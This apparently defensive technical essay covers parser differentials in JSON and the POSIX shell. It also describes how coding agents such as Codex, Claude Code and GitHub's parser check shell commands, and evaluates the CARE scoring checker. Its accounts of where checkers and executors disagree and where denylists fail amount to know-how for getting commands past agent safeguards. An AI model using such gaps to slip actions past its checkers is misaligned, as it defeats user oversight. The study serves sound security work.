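The best-known gap concerns repeated names. In `{"valve": 3, "percent": 40}` the names are `valve` and `percent`. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the current internet standard, writes that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in such documents is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. If a name occurs twice, the behaviour of the receiving software is "unpredictable". Many programs report only the last value, others refuse the object, and some report every value.

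The people in charge of JSON have long known about this. Tim Bray, who later edited the standard, compared three definitions of JSON in a 2013 blog post, *JSON Lesson*. One didn't mention repeated names, another recommended against them, and the JavaScript definition had later values overwrite earlier ones. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), Crockford, who wrote the first JSON specification, regretted that it was too late to change the recommendation's SHOULD to a MUST, because some JavaScript programmers had taken SHOULD to mean "DON'T HAVE TO". He suggested a compromise in which parsers should reject repeated names, but any that accepted them had to use the last value. The 2017 standard contains neither rule.

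In October 2025, somebody reported that the standard contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard, on this point. A reviewer rejected the report the next day (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025). Both standards are supposed to have the same grammar, but a proof that they do would not settle which of two values counts.

Parsers can also read numbers differently. The grammar allows numbers of any length, but programs may limit the range and precision they accept. Many store every number in a 64-bit format called double precision, which has 53 bits for the digits. This format can exactly represent every whole number from −(2^53 − 1) to 2^53 − 1, or up to about nine quadrillion in either direction. Beyond that range, some whole numbers are rounded, so 2^53 + 1 becomes 2^53. One parser may therefore keep a nineteen-digit order number unchanged while another rounds it to the number of a different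 order.

JSON also allows a writer to replace any character in a string with a numeric code, so the same word can be written in many ways, and a program that compares words without decoding them first may treat equal words as different. The grammar allows half of a two-part character code, which stands for no character, and Bray again calls the result unpredictable. Finally, a parser that accepts every valid JSON text may also accept text that is not JSON.

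### Canonical forms

*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter version of JSON that keeps the syntax but forbids the constructions that programs are known to treat differently. A receiver may reject any message that breaks these rules, and the designers of a protocol can require it to.

I-JSON still allows many spellings of the same value, but a digital signature matches only the exact bytes that somebody signed. In *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman therefore define a procedure that gives every I-JSON value one spelling. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names, and writes each string and number in a fixed way. For example, `{"valve": 3, "percent": 4e1}` and `{"percent": 40.0, "valve": 3}` both become `{"percent":40,"valve":3}`.

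| | JSON standard | I-JSON | JCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | Discouraged, with unpredictable results | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Numbers beyond double precision | Each program may set its own limits | Discouraged, with strings recommended instead | Excluded, with strings recommended instead |
| Incomplete character codes | Allowed, with unpredictable results | Forbidden | The program must stop with an error |
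| Order of names | No meaning, but some libraries reveal it | No meaning | Fixed |
| Spaces and alternative spellings | Allowed | Allowed | One permitted form |

JCS is an informational document and is not on the official standards track. A program has to parse a text before rewriting it in canonical form, so the rewriting can change a value. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a seventeen-digit number loses its last digit. Some accented letters have two encodings that look the same on screen, and JCS deliberately keeps them distinct. Canonical text protects an agent only if the executor receives it. If the checker examines a canonical copy and the executor parses the original, the two can still disagree.

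In I-JSON, Bray recommends that receivers ignore names they don't recognize, so that designers can add fields to a protocol without breaking older software. This is sensible for a weather service but risky for an agent's tool calls, because a checker might ignore a field that the executor acts on.

### Parsing once

The more thorough fix is to have only one parser. Sassaman and colleagues praised Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, for his advice to avoid parsing whenever possible. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz have since applied much the same idea to tool calls.

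A single trusted component receives the text and parses it, and it can reasonably use the I-JSON rules to decide what to refuse. If an argument is itself a string of JSON that the tool would later parse, the component parses that as well. It then compares the result with the schema that the developer approved for the tool and keeps only the declared fields. It should also convert types and fill in default values, since any later component that did so would be interpreting the call again. The component can either drop an undeclared field or refuse the whole call. Dropping the field is enough for single reading, but a refusal signals to the model that something was wrong.

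The checker examines the parsed object, and if it approves, the executor receives that object instead of the original text. Let p be the single parser, including the clean-up. Then the checker's reading C(s) and the executor's reading X(s) both equal p(s) for every accepted string s. The two readings match even if p has a bug, though both may then differ from the intended command.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built 7,412 inputs to defeat their own design, and it stopped all of them. Strict validation alone failed against an attacker who knew the defence, and so did checking the parsed call but forwarding the original text. Although the designers wrote the test inputs themselves, the result is plausible because the design removes the second reading instead of trying to predict it.

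If a person approves the calls, the screen has to show the same object that the executor receives, because displaying a message also involves interpreting it. Ali and colleagues describe a comparable flaw in PDF software that let an attacker change what a signed document displayed while its signature still counted as valid.

The design is simplest when the checker and executor run in the same program. If the executor is on another machine, the object has to be turned back into text to be sent. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz have the trusted component seal the call together with its identification number, so that nobody can alter it on the way or attach the approval to a different call. But the seal protects only the bytes, and the executor still has to parse them. If w is the code that writes an object a as text, and q is the executor's parser, then single reading requires q(w(a)) = a for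 every object a that the checker may approve. This is easier to satisfy than agreement on every string a model might write, because w produces only one form of each object.

### What a verified parser proves

For some formats, programmers can prove that a value survives this round trip. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that turns the description of a binary message format into code for parsing and writing messages. F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies that this code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, that parsing a written message returns the original value, and that no two different byte strings parse to the same value. The team used EverParse for the message formats of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

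The proofs show that the code matches a formal specification, which the tool derives from the developer's description. They do not show that this specification matches the published standard or the designer's intentions, so a person has to check that by reading it. Users also have to trust F\*, the automated solver it relies on, the translation to C, and the C compiler. The proofs cover only the generated code, so they do not help if the other end uses a hand-written parser.

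Ordinary JSON lacks the canonical-form property because each value can be written in many ways. Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) have since verified a parser for CBOR, a binary format that represents much the same data as JSON, and proved that its deterministic subset gives each value exactly one encoding. A developer who controls both ends of the connection would probably be safer sending approved calls in such a format than in JSON.

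### Single reading and its limits

Parsing a structured call only once ensures that it has a single reading, and a verified parser can extend this across a network. Neither makes the call's effect independent of the system's state or easier to predict. If a call opens a valve by ten more points, the valve's final position still depends on where it started, and a Python program in a declared field is as hard to predict as before.

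Parsing a message once guarantees a single reading only down to the level that was parsed. In `{"command": "mv *.png Screenshots"}`, the value is a string, so parsing the JSON once guarantees only that the checker and bash receive the same twenty characters. If a string contains JSON, the trusted component can parse that too, because a tool can accept the resulting object in place of the string. But bash takes a line of text and parses it by its own rules, so a developer who wants to check that line must either match bash's parser or start programs without bash.

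## How a shell turns a line of text into running programs

To match a shell's parser, a checker would have to follow every step the shell takes. Consider a line that only lists pictures:

`ls -l ~/Desktop/*.png`

The program `ls` prints file names, and `-l` adds details such as size and date. The line changes nothing on the disk, but its meaning depends on a user setting, the contents of a folder and a list of places where programs are stored.

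### One line, step by step

The shell first reads the characters one at a time. The Open Group gives ten rules for finding where each token (a word or an operator) begins and ends. Here the spaces separate three words: `ls`, `-l` and `~/Desktop/*.png`. The line has no operators, but a semicolon outside quotation marks would be one.

Next, the shell fits the tokens into its grammar. These three words form a "simple command", the basic unit of pipelines, loops and conditionals. A word's role depends on its position, so `for` begins a loop at the start of a command but is an ordinary word after `ls`.

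The shell then performs expansion. The tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the shell replaces it with the value of a variable called HOME, say `/home/ana`. Next it looks in `/home/ana/Desktop` for names ending in `.png`. If it finds `cat.png` and `my dog.png`, the third word becomes two strings. The space in `my dog.png` doesn't split that name, because the shell has already finished splitting words.

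The first string is the command name. Since it contains no slash, the shell has to work out what it refers to. Certain built-in commands come first, then any function that an earlier command defined under that name. Only after these does the shell search the folders listed in the variable PATH for a file called `ls`. It starts that file with this argument vector:

`ls`, `-l`, `/home/ana/Desktop/cat.png`, `/home/ana/Desktop/my dog.png`

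`ls` does not receive the asterisk; it receives the same four strings it would have received if the user had typed both names in full. If the operating system rejects the file because it is not in an executable format, the shell normally treats the file as a script and starts another shell to run it.

If the line had ended in `> list.txt`, the shell would have opened that file itself and, by default, erased any existing contents. It would not have passed the operator or the file name to `ls`, so a checker that looked only at the arguments of `ls`, a program that never writes to files, would miss an overwritten file.

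### Word expansion

Expansion is the step that most clearly separates the shell from other programming languages, as Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, explain. Most languages evaluate an expression by evaluating its parts. The shell usually treats the parts as strings and replaces special codes inside them. It does this in four stages, with seven components in all:

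1. Tilde expansion, parameter expansion, command substitution and arithmetic expansion insert home folders, the values of variables, the output of other commands and the results of calculations.
2. Field splitting divides the inserted text into separate strings, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks.
3. Pathname expansion replaces patterns such as `*.png` with matching file names.
4. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks and backslashes that controlled the earlier stages.

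Greenberg and Blatt illustrate field splitting with a variable `x` that holds the text `a b`, in a folder with three files named `a`, `b` and `c`. They illustrate filename patterns in another folder, where the names beginning with "a" are `ap`, `app`, `appall`, `apparition`, `appendix` and `applejack`.

| Line | Argument vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls $x` | `ls`, `a`, `b` | Lists two files |
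| `ls "$x"` | `ls`, `a b` | Error, because no file has that name |
| `echo appa*` | `echo`, `appall`, `apparition` | Prints two names |
| `echo "a*"` | `echo`, `a*` | Prints the pattern itself |

Double quotes keep the value of `x` in one piece and stop the shell from treating the asterisk as a pattern. Without them, the number of arguments depends on which files exist. If somebody deletes `appall`, the third line produces a shorter vector. If no name matches, the shell passes on the pattern unchanged. *Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists quoting among the most common problem areas in Bash scripts.

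Command substitution is a deeper difficulty because it makes expansion depend on execution. In `echo $(date)`, the shell has to run `date` before it knows what to pass to `echo`. In Greenberg and Blatt's model, the shell opens a channel for the output, starts a second shell to run the inner command, collects everything the command prints, and waits for it to finish. It then inserts the text without the line breaks at the end. The inner command's own words also need expansion and may contain further commands, so expansion and execution are mutually recursive.

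A variable can also determine whether the inner command runs. In an example from The Open Group, `${x:-$(ls)}` runs `ls` only if `x` is unset or empty. Expansion can also change variables. For example, `echo $((y += x))` prints the sum of `y` and `x` and stores it in `y`.

A checker might expand the line exactly as the shell would and then judge the resulting argument vector. If the line contains a command substitution, the checker would have to run part of the action to decide whether to allow it.

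A mistake in expansion caused an updater for Steam, a games platform, to wipe several users' files. According to Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, the script used command substitution to work out which folder to clear. In some circumstances the result was empty, and the deletion then applied to everything the user was allowed to delete. The repair is to stop if the value is empty or points to the top of the file system. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in scripts, warns about the original line. But Lazarek and colleagues found that it fails to recognize one obviously safe repair, and fails to identify an obviously unsafe version that differs from the safe one by a single character.

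### A working model of the shell

Reasoning about such scripts requires an exact account of what the shell does. Greenberg and Blatt wrote one, called Smoosh. It is a small-step semantics, a set of rules that each describe one small change. Given the shell's current state and the command still to run, a rule determines the next state and what remains of the command. The state includes variables, functions, aliases, the current folder and the result of the last command.

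The rules are also a program, so Smoosh can be used and tested as an ordinary shell. Its two core functions are 1,034 lines long and reach the operating system through 40 calls, which can act on a real machine or a simulated one. In the simulation, a user can watch each expansion. The simulated machine does not run external programs or track file contents, so it can show how an argument vector is built but not what a program like `mv` does with it. Smoosh also uses the parser from another shell, dash, so it does not provide an independent account of parsing.

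Greenberg and Blatt compared Smoosh with seven other shells on the official POSIX tests, the tests of a shell library called Modernish, and a test suite of their own. The numbers of failed tests were as follows.

| Shell | POSIX (418 tests) | Modernish (312 tests) | Smoosh's own (161 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bash | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 3 | 42 |
| zsh | could not run | 3 | 52 |
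| OSH | could not run | could not run | 77 |
| mksh | 35 | 3 | 34 |
| ksh93 | 23 | 17 | 41 |
| yash | 22 | 1 | 43 |

The last column favours Smoosh, since its designers wrote those tests, and they admit that some are too strict. The versions tested are also old. The official suite is better evidence, and none of the seven established shells passed all of it. Bash's behaviour even depends on its mode. It failed four of the official tests in its strict POSIX mode, which it enters when started under the name `sh`, and eight outside it.

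The standard allows some disagreement between shells. In the 2017 edition, Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified", which covers valid input whose result the standard leaves open, and 17 of "undefined", which covers invalid input. One unspecified case is a loop that calls a function containing `break`, the command for leaving a loop. Most shells they examined stay in the loop, but zsh and an older version of bash leave it. The 2024 edition still has many such gaps, including what happens when a command is named `print`, `local` or `source`.

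A checker that follows the standard perfectly can still misread a line that the standard allows, so its designer has to build it to match one particular shell, version and mode.

### When parsing depends on another program

For most programming languages, whether a text parses depends on the text alone. The shell is an exception because of aliases. An alias is a name that the shell replaces with stored text before it parses the command. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, give this example:

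```
if ./foo; then
  alias mystery="for"
else
  alias mystery=""
fi
mystery i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

If the program `./foo` succeeds, `mystery` stands for `for`, and the last line is a loop that prints "a" and "b". If `./foo` fails, `mystery` stands for nothing, so the last line starts with a command named `i`, and the `do` after the semicolon is a syntax error because it belongs to no loop. Whether this script is well formed therefore depends on the outcome of another program.

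The shell can parse the example because it runs each complete command before it parses the next. A checker parsing the whole script in advance would have to determine whether `./foo` will succeed. No method can do that for every program, so static parsing of shell scripts (parsing them without running them) is undecidable.

A parser can avoid this undecidability if it is allowed to refuse some scripts. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) observes that parsing becomes decidable again if aliases may appear only at the top level of a script, outside conditionals and loops. The alias's replacement text presumably has to be fixed too, because it could otherwise come from a program's output. Bash ignores aliases in scripts unless someone enables them or starts Bash in POSIX mode.

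The command `eval` joins its arguments into a new line and has the shell run it, so the text the shell has to parse may not exist until the script is running.

Even without aliases and `eval`, the shell is awkward to parse. A finite automaton can find the words in most languages, but the shell requires a stack because command substitutions can nest to any depth inside a single word. A line break can have four different meanings, depending on where it occurs. And `$((` may begin either a calculation or a command, so the shell has to try parsing it as a calculation first.

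### What 31,521 real scripts look like

The CoLiS project set out to verify the maintainer scripts of Debian, a large Linux distribution. These scripts run with full administrator rights whenever somebody installs, upgrades or removes a package, so a mistake in one can damage the whole system. Before analysing the scripts, the researchers needed a parser they could compare with the standard, which they built and later named Morbig.

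Jeannerod and colleagues copied the standard's grammar rules into their parser unchanged. When a word such as `for` might be a keyword, the parser tries it as one and backtracks if that causes a syntax error. As a result, they needed only about 250 lines of hand-written code to handle the shell's peculiarities. They counted about 5,000 such lines in bash, which supports a larger language.

Debian's unstable version contained 31,832 maintainer scripts in November 2016, 31,521 of them POSIX shell scripts. The parser succeeded on 31,484 of these (99.88 percent), taking an average of 12 milliseconds each. Régis-Gianas and Treinen reported that by May 2018 it handled all of them.

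Success here means only that the parser accepted the script and built a tree. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the tree correct, and suggest running the parsed scripts through an interpreter and comparing the results with those of existing shells. In their 2018 talk, Régis-Gianas and Treinen asked whether they trusted Morbig yet and answered "Of course NO!" The tool aims to cover only what Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018), in *Morbig*, call a "well-defined and realistic subset" of the POSIX shell.

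The worst case hardly ever occurred. In the whole collection, `alias` appeared twice, both times at the top level, and `eval` appeared 42 times in 30 files. Other features that complicate analysis were also rare or predictable:

- Of 3,564 `for` loops, at least 2,078 ran over a list written out in the script, so an analyst could replace the loop with a fixed series of commands.
- Only one of 3,455 functions called itself.
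- More than 80 percent of the `case` statements, which choose between branches, tested the script's first argument, and Debian's policy fixes the values this argument can have.

Debian package maintainers work under shared rules, and many of their scripts come from shared templates. Jeannerod and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 52 templates completely covered 64.3 percent of the maintainer scripts in an older Debian release. Jeannerod and Treinen write in *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* that Debian policy calls for POSIX shell with a few listed extensions and discourages some other shells.

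An AI agent's commands may be less regular, because the model writes them for a single job and hostile text in a file or web page may influence what it writes. The Debian figures therefore do not show how many agent commands a parser like Morbig would accept. They do suggest that a checker can refuse conditional aliases and `eval` without losing much that ordinary system administration needs.

A parser can build the same correct tree for a script on every machine, but what the script does may still depend on the machine's file system. Régis-Gianas and Treinen describe a Debian script that was meant to delete empty files when a user removed a mail program. It searched for anything of size zero, apparently on the assumption that folders never have size zero, but on one user's file system they could. The search returned a folder, the deletion command did not remove it, and the package removal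 failed. Limiting the search to ordinary files fixes the bug.

The project later used symbolic execution, which follows a script with placeholders instead of actual values and so covers many situations at once. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts* describes the resulting software, which checks for violations of Debian's policy.

### Where the shell fails the three conditions

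The full shell fails single reading, state-independence and predictability, and it fails each at more than one step.

| Step | What matters besides the line itself | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tokens and parsing | Aliases, shell version and mode | Single reading |
| Expansion | Variables, file names, output of other commands | All three |
| Finding the program | Functions, built-in commands, PATH | Single reading, state-independence |
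| Running the program | Files, settings and everything else it uses | State-independence, predictability |

Expansion is the step that makes a command hardest to check before it runs. Even a checker that used the shell's own parser would need the same variables and folder contents to derive the same argument vector. If the line contains a command substitution, the arguments can't in general be predicted even from a perfect copy of the machine's state, because the inner command can be any program.

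These failures arise when a checker has to handle the full shell language. In `ls -l`, a checker can easily find the words, and the shell expands nothing. If the checker can also establish that no alias or function has replaced `ls`, and which file PATH leads to, it can derive the same argument vector as the shell.

### Starting a program without a shell

According to The Open Group, the shell starts an ordinary program in a way equivalent to calling `execl`, a system function that takes the location of a program and a list of arguments. An application can make such a call itself. The model would then propose a list instead of a line:

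`{"argv": ["mv", "cat.png", "my dog.png", "Screenshots"]}`

The application parses the JSON once, the checker examines the four strings, and the operating system passes those same strings to `mv`. No component splits them again. Aliases and variables don't affect them, and a semicolon in a file name has no special meaning. If the application gives the program's full path, it also avoids the PATH search. Until the program starts, the command can be interpreted in only one way.

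The asterisk loses its special meaning too. If the model proposes `["mv", "*.png", "Screenshots"]`, `mv` looks for a file literally named `*.png` and normally fails. The model first has to request a listing of the folder and then name each file to move. This takes an extra step, but it gives the checker every file name. The files could still change between the listing and the move, although a picture added in between won't be moved.

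Without a shell, the application has to provide its own way to send one program's output to another, write output to a file, or repeat a command. Many jobs need none of these features. For those that do, the application can offer separate tools, each with its own checks.

The program still interprets its arguments. The operating system delivers a list of strings without marking which are options and which are file names, and each program sorts them by its own rules. To count how Debian's scripts used various commands, Jeannerod and colleagues had to write a small specification for each command they analysed, listing its options, how many values each option takes, and whether several can be combined, as when `rm -rf` means the same as `rm -r -f`. A single option can change the action. The scripts called `ln`, which creates links between files, 605 times. In 596 cases the option `-s` made it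 create a symbolic link, a pointer to a path. In the other nine it created a hard link, a second name for the same file.

A checker that doesn't implement these rules can therefore interpret arguments differently from the program it is checking, just as two JSON parsers can interpret the same message differently. The most common problem is a file name that begins with a hyphen, which the program may treat as an option. Many programs accept two hyphens to mark the end of the options, and an application can insert this marker itself before any file names. It can also write each file's full path, which begins with a slash.

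Some programs treat an argument, or text they read while running, as a further command. The standard defines a `-c` option for `sh` that takes a command line as its value. An argument vector that uses this option starts a shell, which carries out every step from tokens to expansion on that command line. `xargs`, which appears 1,907 times in the Debian scripts, reads text and builds new argument vectors from it. For such programs, a checker can determine little about what will run from the exact arguments.

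Even an ordinary program's behavior can be hard to predict from its arguments. Lazarek and colleagues call commands "fundamentally opaque" because different developers write them in many languages, often distribute them only in compiled form, and give them options that vary between systems. They propose using a language model to extract each command's options from its manual. Software would then run the command in many test environments, record what it does, and turn the results into rules. The rule for `rm -f -r` with an existing path would be that the path no longer exists afterwards and the command reports success.

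Such rules could help a checker with or without a shell, but their reliability would depend on the test environments. Tests on common file systems might never include a folder of size zero, the case that broke the Debian script. The program's behaviour can also depend on environment variables, the current folder and its own configuration files, none of which appear in the argument vector.

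## How coding agents check shell commands before running them

Most coding agents still send their commands to a shell as text. The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before each line runs, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests and eventually stop paying close attention. Developers therefore add a checker that lets routine commands through to the shell and asks the user only about the rest.

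Most checkers use lists. An allowlist names commands that the agent may run without asking the user, and a denylist names commands that it may not run. A gap in an allowlist leads to an unnecessary question, whereas a gap in a denylist lets through a command that the list was meant to stop. Closing every gap in a denylist would require knowing every way that any program on the machine can produce the unwanted effect. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, studied 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent were incomplete, depending on the operation.

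### A small language inside the shell

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs commands in a sandbox, and rules determine which ones it may run outside. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the format, which is still experimental. Each rule contains a pattern, which Codex compares with the start of the command's argument vector, and a decision to allow the command, ask the user or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision.

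*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a pattern from the company's own configuration, `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`, which lets Codex view or list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. The command's words must match the pattern one by one from the beginning, so this rule doesn't approve the command if the model puts an option between `pr` and `view`.

The model often sends a bash script instead of a single argument vector. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, with no variables, wildcards, redirections, command substitutions or loops. For example, Codex turns `mv cat.png Screenshots && ls Screenshots` into two argument vectors and applies the rules to each.

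The scripts that Codex splits form a small language inside the shell's large one. A simplified grammar for it takes two lines:

`script → command | script operator command`

`command → word | command word`

Codex can always determine whether a script belongs to this small language because the language is regular, even though no method can parse every shell script in advance.

In the small language, the shell has nothing to expand and very little to interpret. With `&&` and `||`, whether a command runs depends on whether the previous one succeeded. A checker can't determine that beforehand, so Codex checks every command as if it will run. Whoever sets up the machine still has to control aliases, functions and PATH.

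Codex finds the commands with tree-sitter, a general parsing library whose bash grammar covers far more than plain words. LangSec researchers would probably prefer a recognizer built only for the small language, because its code would be short enough to check by hand.

### What the fallback costs

Codex treats any other script as a single `bash` command with the full script as its argument. `mv *.png Screenshots` contains an asterisk, so a rule that allows `mv` does not apply. The user could allow `bash`, but that would approve every script of this kind.

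OpenAI calls the fallback conservative, which is true for allow rules. But rules that forbid a particular program can't match commands inside an unsplit script either, so the design is safe only if a script that matches no rule stays in the sandbox or waits for approval.

The burden on the user depends on how the model writes commands. In a February 2026 note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of Codex's code, the developer Dylan Hurd wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "really likes to write complicated shell scripts". The model also suggested approval rules for these scripts, but some rules would not have approved the script they accompanied. Hurd changed Codex to hide those suggestions, though he expected users would then see more suggestions that were too specific. A rule that matches only one long script doesn't help the user when the next script is slightly different.

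OpenAI reduces the interruptions by letting a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox and approve those it considers low-risk. Getting the model to write simpler commands also reduces them and takes fewer resources. Each rule can include a reason, which Codex may show when it refuses a command, and OpenAI recommends that the reason name an alternative. Given the reason for a refusal, a model can often rewrite the command in the small language.

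### Command names and a default of refusal

GitHub also runs agents in automated workflows, where there may be nobody to ask. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft that reached version 1.1.0 in July 2026, describes a checker that extracts much less from a script than Codex does. It looks only for the names of commands:

1. The parser splits the text at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks, but not inside quotation marks or command substitutions.
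2. In each piece, it skips any variable assignments at the start and words such as `then` and `do`. The next word is the command name. A piece that begins with a redirection or with a word such as `for` yields no name.
3. It collects the names and removes duplicates.

From `mv *.png Screenshots && ls Screenshots`, the parser extracts the names `mv` and `ls`. It ignores arguments, so the asterisk makes no difference. The allowlist has to cover every name extracted from a script. If there are none, the software must refuse the script unless a rule containing exactly the same command text approves it. GitHub explicitly forbids developers to treat an empty list of names as permission.

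This default-deny rule compensates for a rather tolerant parser, which must return a result for every input, even one with a missing quotation mark. LangSec classes this as permissive processing of invalid input. GitHub requires that unparseable input be refused, but the parser can signal a problem only by returning nothing. A separate "malformed" result would make the requirement easier to meet.

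GitHub's *Copilot SDK Driver Specification* requires the program that applies the allowlist to approve everything if the allowlist is empty or the configuration is missing. A developer who deletes the last entry therefore gets an unrestricted agent, though they might have expected one that could do nothing. In the specification's list of tests, however, a missing configuration defers to a default policy, so two programmers could implement it differently. It would be safer if the format's existing `allowAllTools` setting were the only way to lift all restrictions.

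A command name reveals little about what a command will do. A rule for `git`, the standard program for tracking versions of code, covers both reading a project's history and deleting parts of it. GitHub's format lets a developer approve a program with any arguments or approve one exact line, with little in between. GitHub warns that the parser "is not a shell sandbox" and that nobody may treat its output as proof of safety.

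### Patterns over arguments

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses patterns, which are more specific than command names but more flexible than exact command lines. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule `Bash(git log *)` covers `git log` followed by any arguments, since an asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

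Claude Code also splits compound commands. It runs one without asking only if every part has permission, and blocks it if any part matches a deny rule, even inside a loop or a command substitution. A deny rule still matches when a command starts with variable assignments, while an allow rule does so only if the variables are among a few that Anthropic considers safe. This asymmetry is a simple way to make the checker err towards refusal where it may be wrong, as it should.

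The three checkers treat the same line, `mv *.png Screenshots && ls Screenshots`, quite differently:

| Checker | What it finds in the line | What needs permission | If it can't analyse a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | One `bash` command, because of the asterisk | The whole script | Treats it as one command |
| GitHub's parser | The names `mv` and `ls` | Both names | Refuses, unless a rule contains the exact text |
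| Claude Code | Two commands with their arguments | The `mv` command, since `ls` is on a built-in read-only list | Asks the user |

Claude Code can handle more command lines than Codex because its developers built in a good deal of information about individual programs. It applies the rules for `npm test` to `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same command with a time limit. It treats `find`, which searches for files, as read-only unless an option makes it delete something. If a line redirects output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the rules for editing. It also asks before running some otherwise harmless programs with a wildcard, because the wildcard could match a file name that begins with a hyphen, which the program could treat as an option.

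Such knowledge is never complete. Anthropic added a check on redirected input in version 2.1.257, one on `tee`'s output files in 2.1.269, and one on some `ps` options in 2.1.290. Each addition improves the checker but depends on somebody noticing that a program needs special treatment.

Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile", giving the example of a rule meant to restrict `curl`, a program that fetches data from the internet, to a single website. Such a rule can fail because the same request can be written in many ways, and the website can forward it elsewhere. Anthropic suggests blocking `curl` and similar programs and giving the model a separate tool for web pages, whose rules match the host name in the address. The check then applies to a structured call, where the address has its own field, instead of a shell command. Anthropic says a deny rule "isn't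 a security boundary around the program" and recommends adding a sandbox that restricts connections, because a model with a shell may still reach the network in other ways.

Other tools work similarly. The code editor Zed parses chained commands and checks each one, and in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, an option that denies a tool overrides one that allows it. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the editor VS Code automatically approves a compound command only if every part matches a rule that allows it and no part matches a rule against approval. The page also describes a parser differential in which VS Code parses commands for the shells zsh and fish with a grammar for bash, so it can miss differences in syntax. Microsoft calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". pkg.go.dev's *bashkit* (2025), the documentation for a small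 checker written in Go, says that the checker is meant to catch a model's straightforward mistakes and "DOES NOT PROVIDE SECURITY against malicious actors".

### Scoring commands

Instead of matching each command against a user's list, *CARE*, published in July 2026, adds up evidence of danger. It first rewrites the command in a normal form, for instance by removing an outer call to another shell and simplifying the quotation marks, and runs nothing while doing so. It then parses the result and assigns four scores from 0 to 1. They cover the kind of command, the files it refers to, its resemblance to 139 known risky patterns, and its structure. The total is a weighted sum:

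`total = 0.3 × kind + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure`

CARE allows commands that total less than 0.15 and denies those that reach 0.35. A command that scores 0.6 for its kind and zero on everything else totals 0.18, which falls in between. CARE denies some of these commands immediately, for example if they would write to a protected location. It sends the rest to a language model, which has to deny any command it is uncertain about.

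The main test used 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91 percent) and blocked 3 of the 329 harmless ones (0.91 percent). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of refusals that were correct, was 85.64 percent, compared with 73.09 percent for the best competing checker. CARE took an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command and consulted the model only 23 times. Without the model, it took 0.34 milliseconds, caught the same dangerous commands and blocked six harmless ones.

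The researchers also switched off parts of the version of CARE without the model to see what each contributed. Removing the analysis of structure lowered the F1 score by less than 2 points, while removing the score for the kind of command, which relies on a hand-made list of what various programs and options do, lowered it by almost 27. So CARE's accuracy depends far more on knowledge about programs than on its analysis of the shell's syntax.

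A second test measured the harm that remains. A language model wrote 600 commands in response to prompts that described attacks, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment. They counted the commands that both passed the checker and succeeded:

| Checker | Successful commands | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 74.83% |
| CARE with the model | 315 | 52.50% |
| CARE without the model | 224 | 37.33% |

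Here the model made the checker worse, because it approved commands that the fixed rules had flagged. This may be partly because the researchers had used the same model to write the commands. They recommend the checker without the model where caution matters more than convenience. A command's success in a test environment is only a rough measure of harm, but it allows a comparison between checkers.

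False positives also rose outside the main test. Full CARE blocked 8 to 13 percent of the harmless commands in further samples from a pool that included some with dangerous-looking words.

### Why a good score is not enough for an exact checker

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. By the paper's estimate, full CARE would stop 76 of the dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistaken, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless commands are so much more common. This is still a large improvement for an agent that would otherwise run everything, and it adds almost no delay.

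A stricter threshold doesn't make CARE an exact checker, which must never approve a command with the forbidden property. In one tested setting, the version without the model caught 96.82 percent of the dangerous commands but blocked 23.10 percent of the harmless ones.

The chance of a miss also grows with repeated attempts. If each dangerous command had an independent 75.91 percent chance of being caught, the chance of at least one in five getting through would be 1 − 0.7591⁵, or about 75 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent whose command is refused may try another way of doing the same thing. CARE checks each command separately and leaves dangers that build up over several commands to other defences.

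CARE's normal form doesn't guarantee a single reading either, because the shell runs the original command and not the rewritten one.

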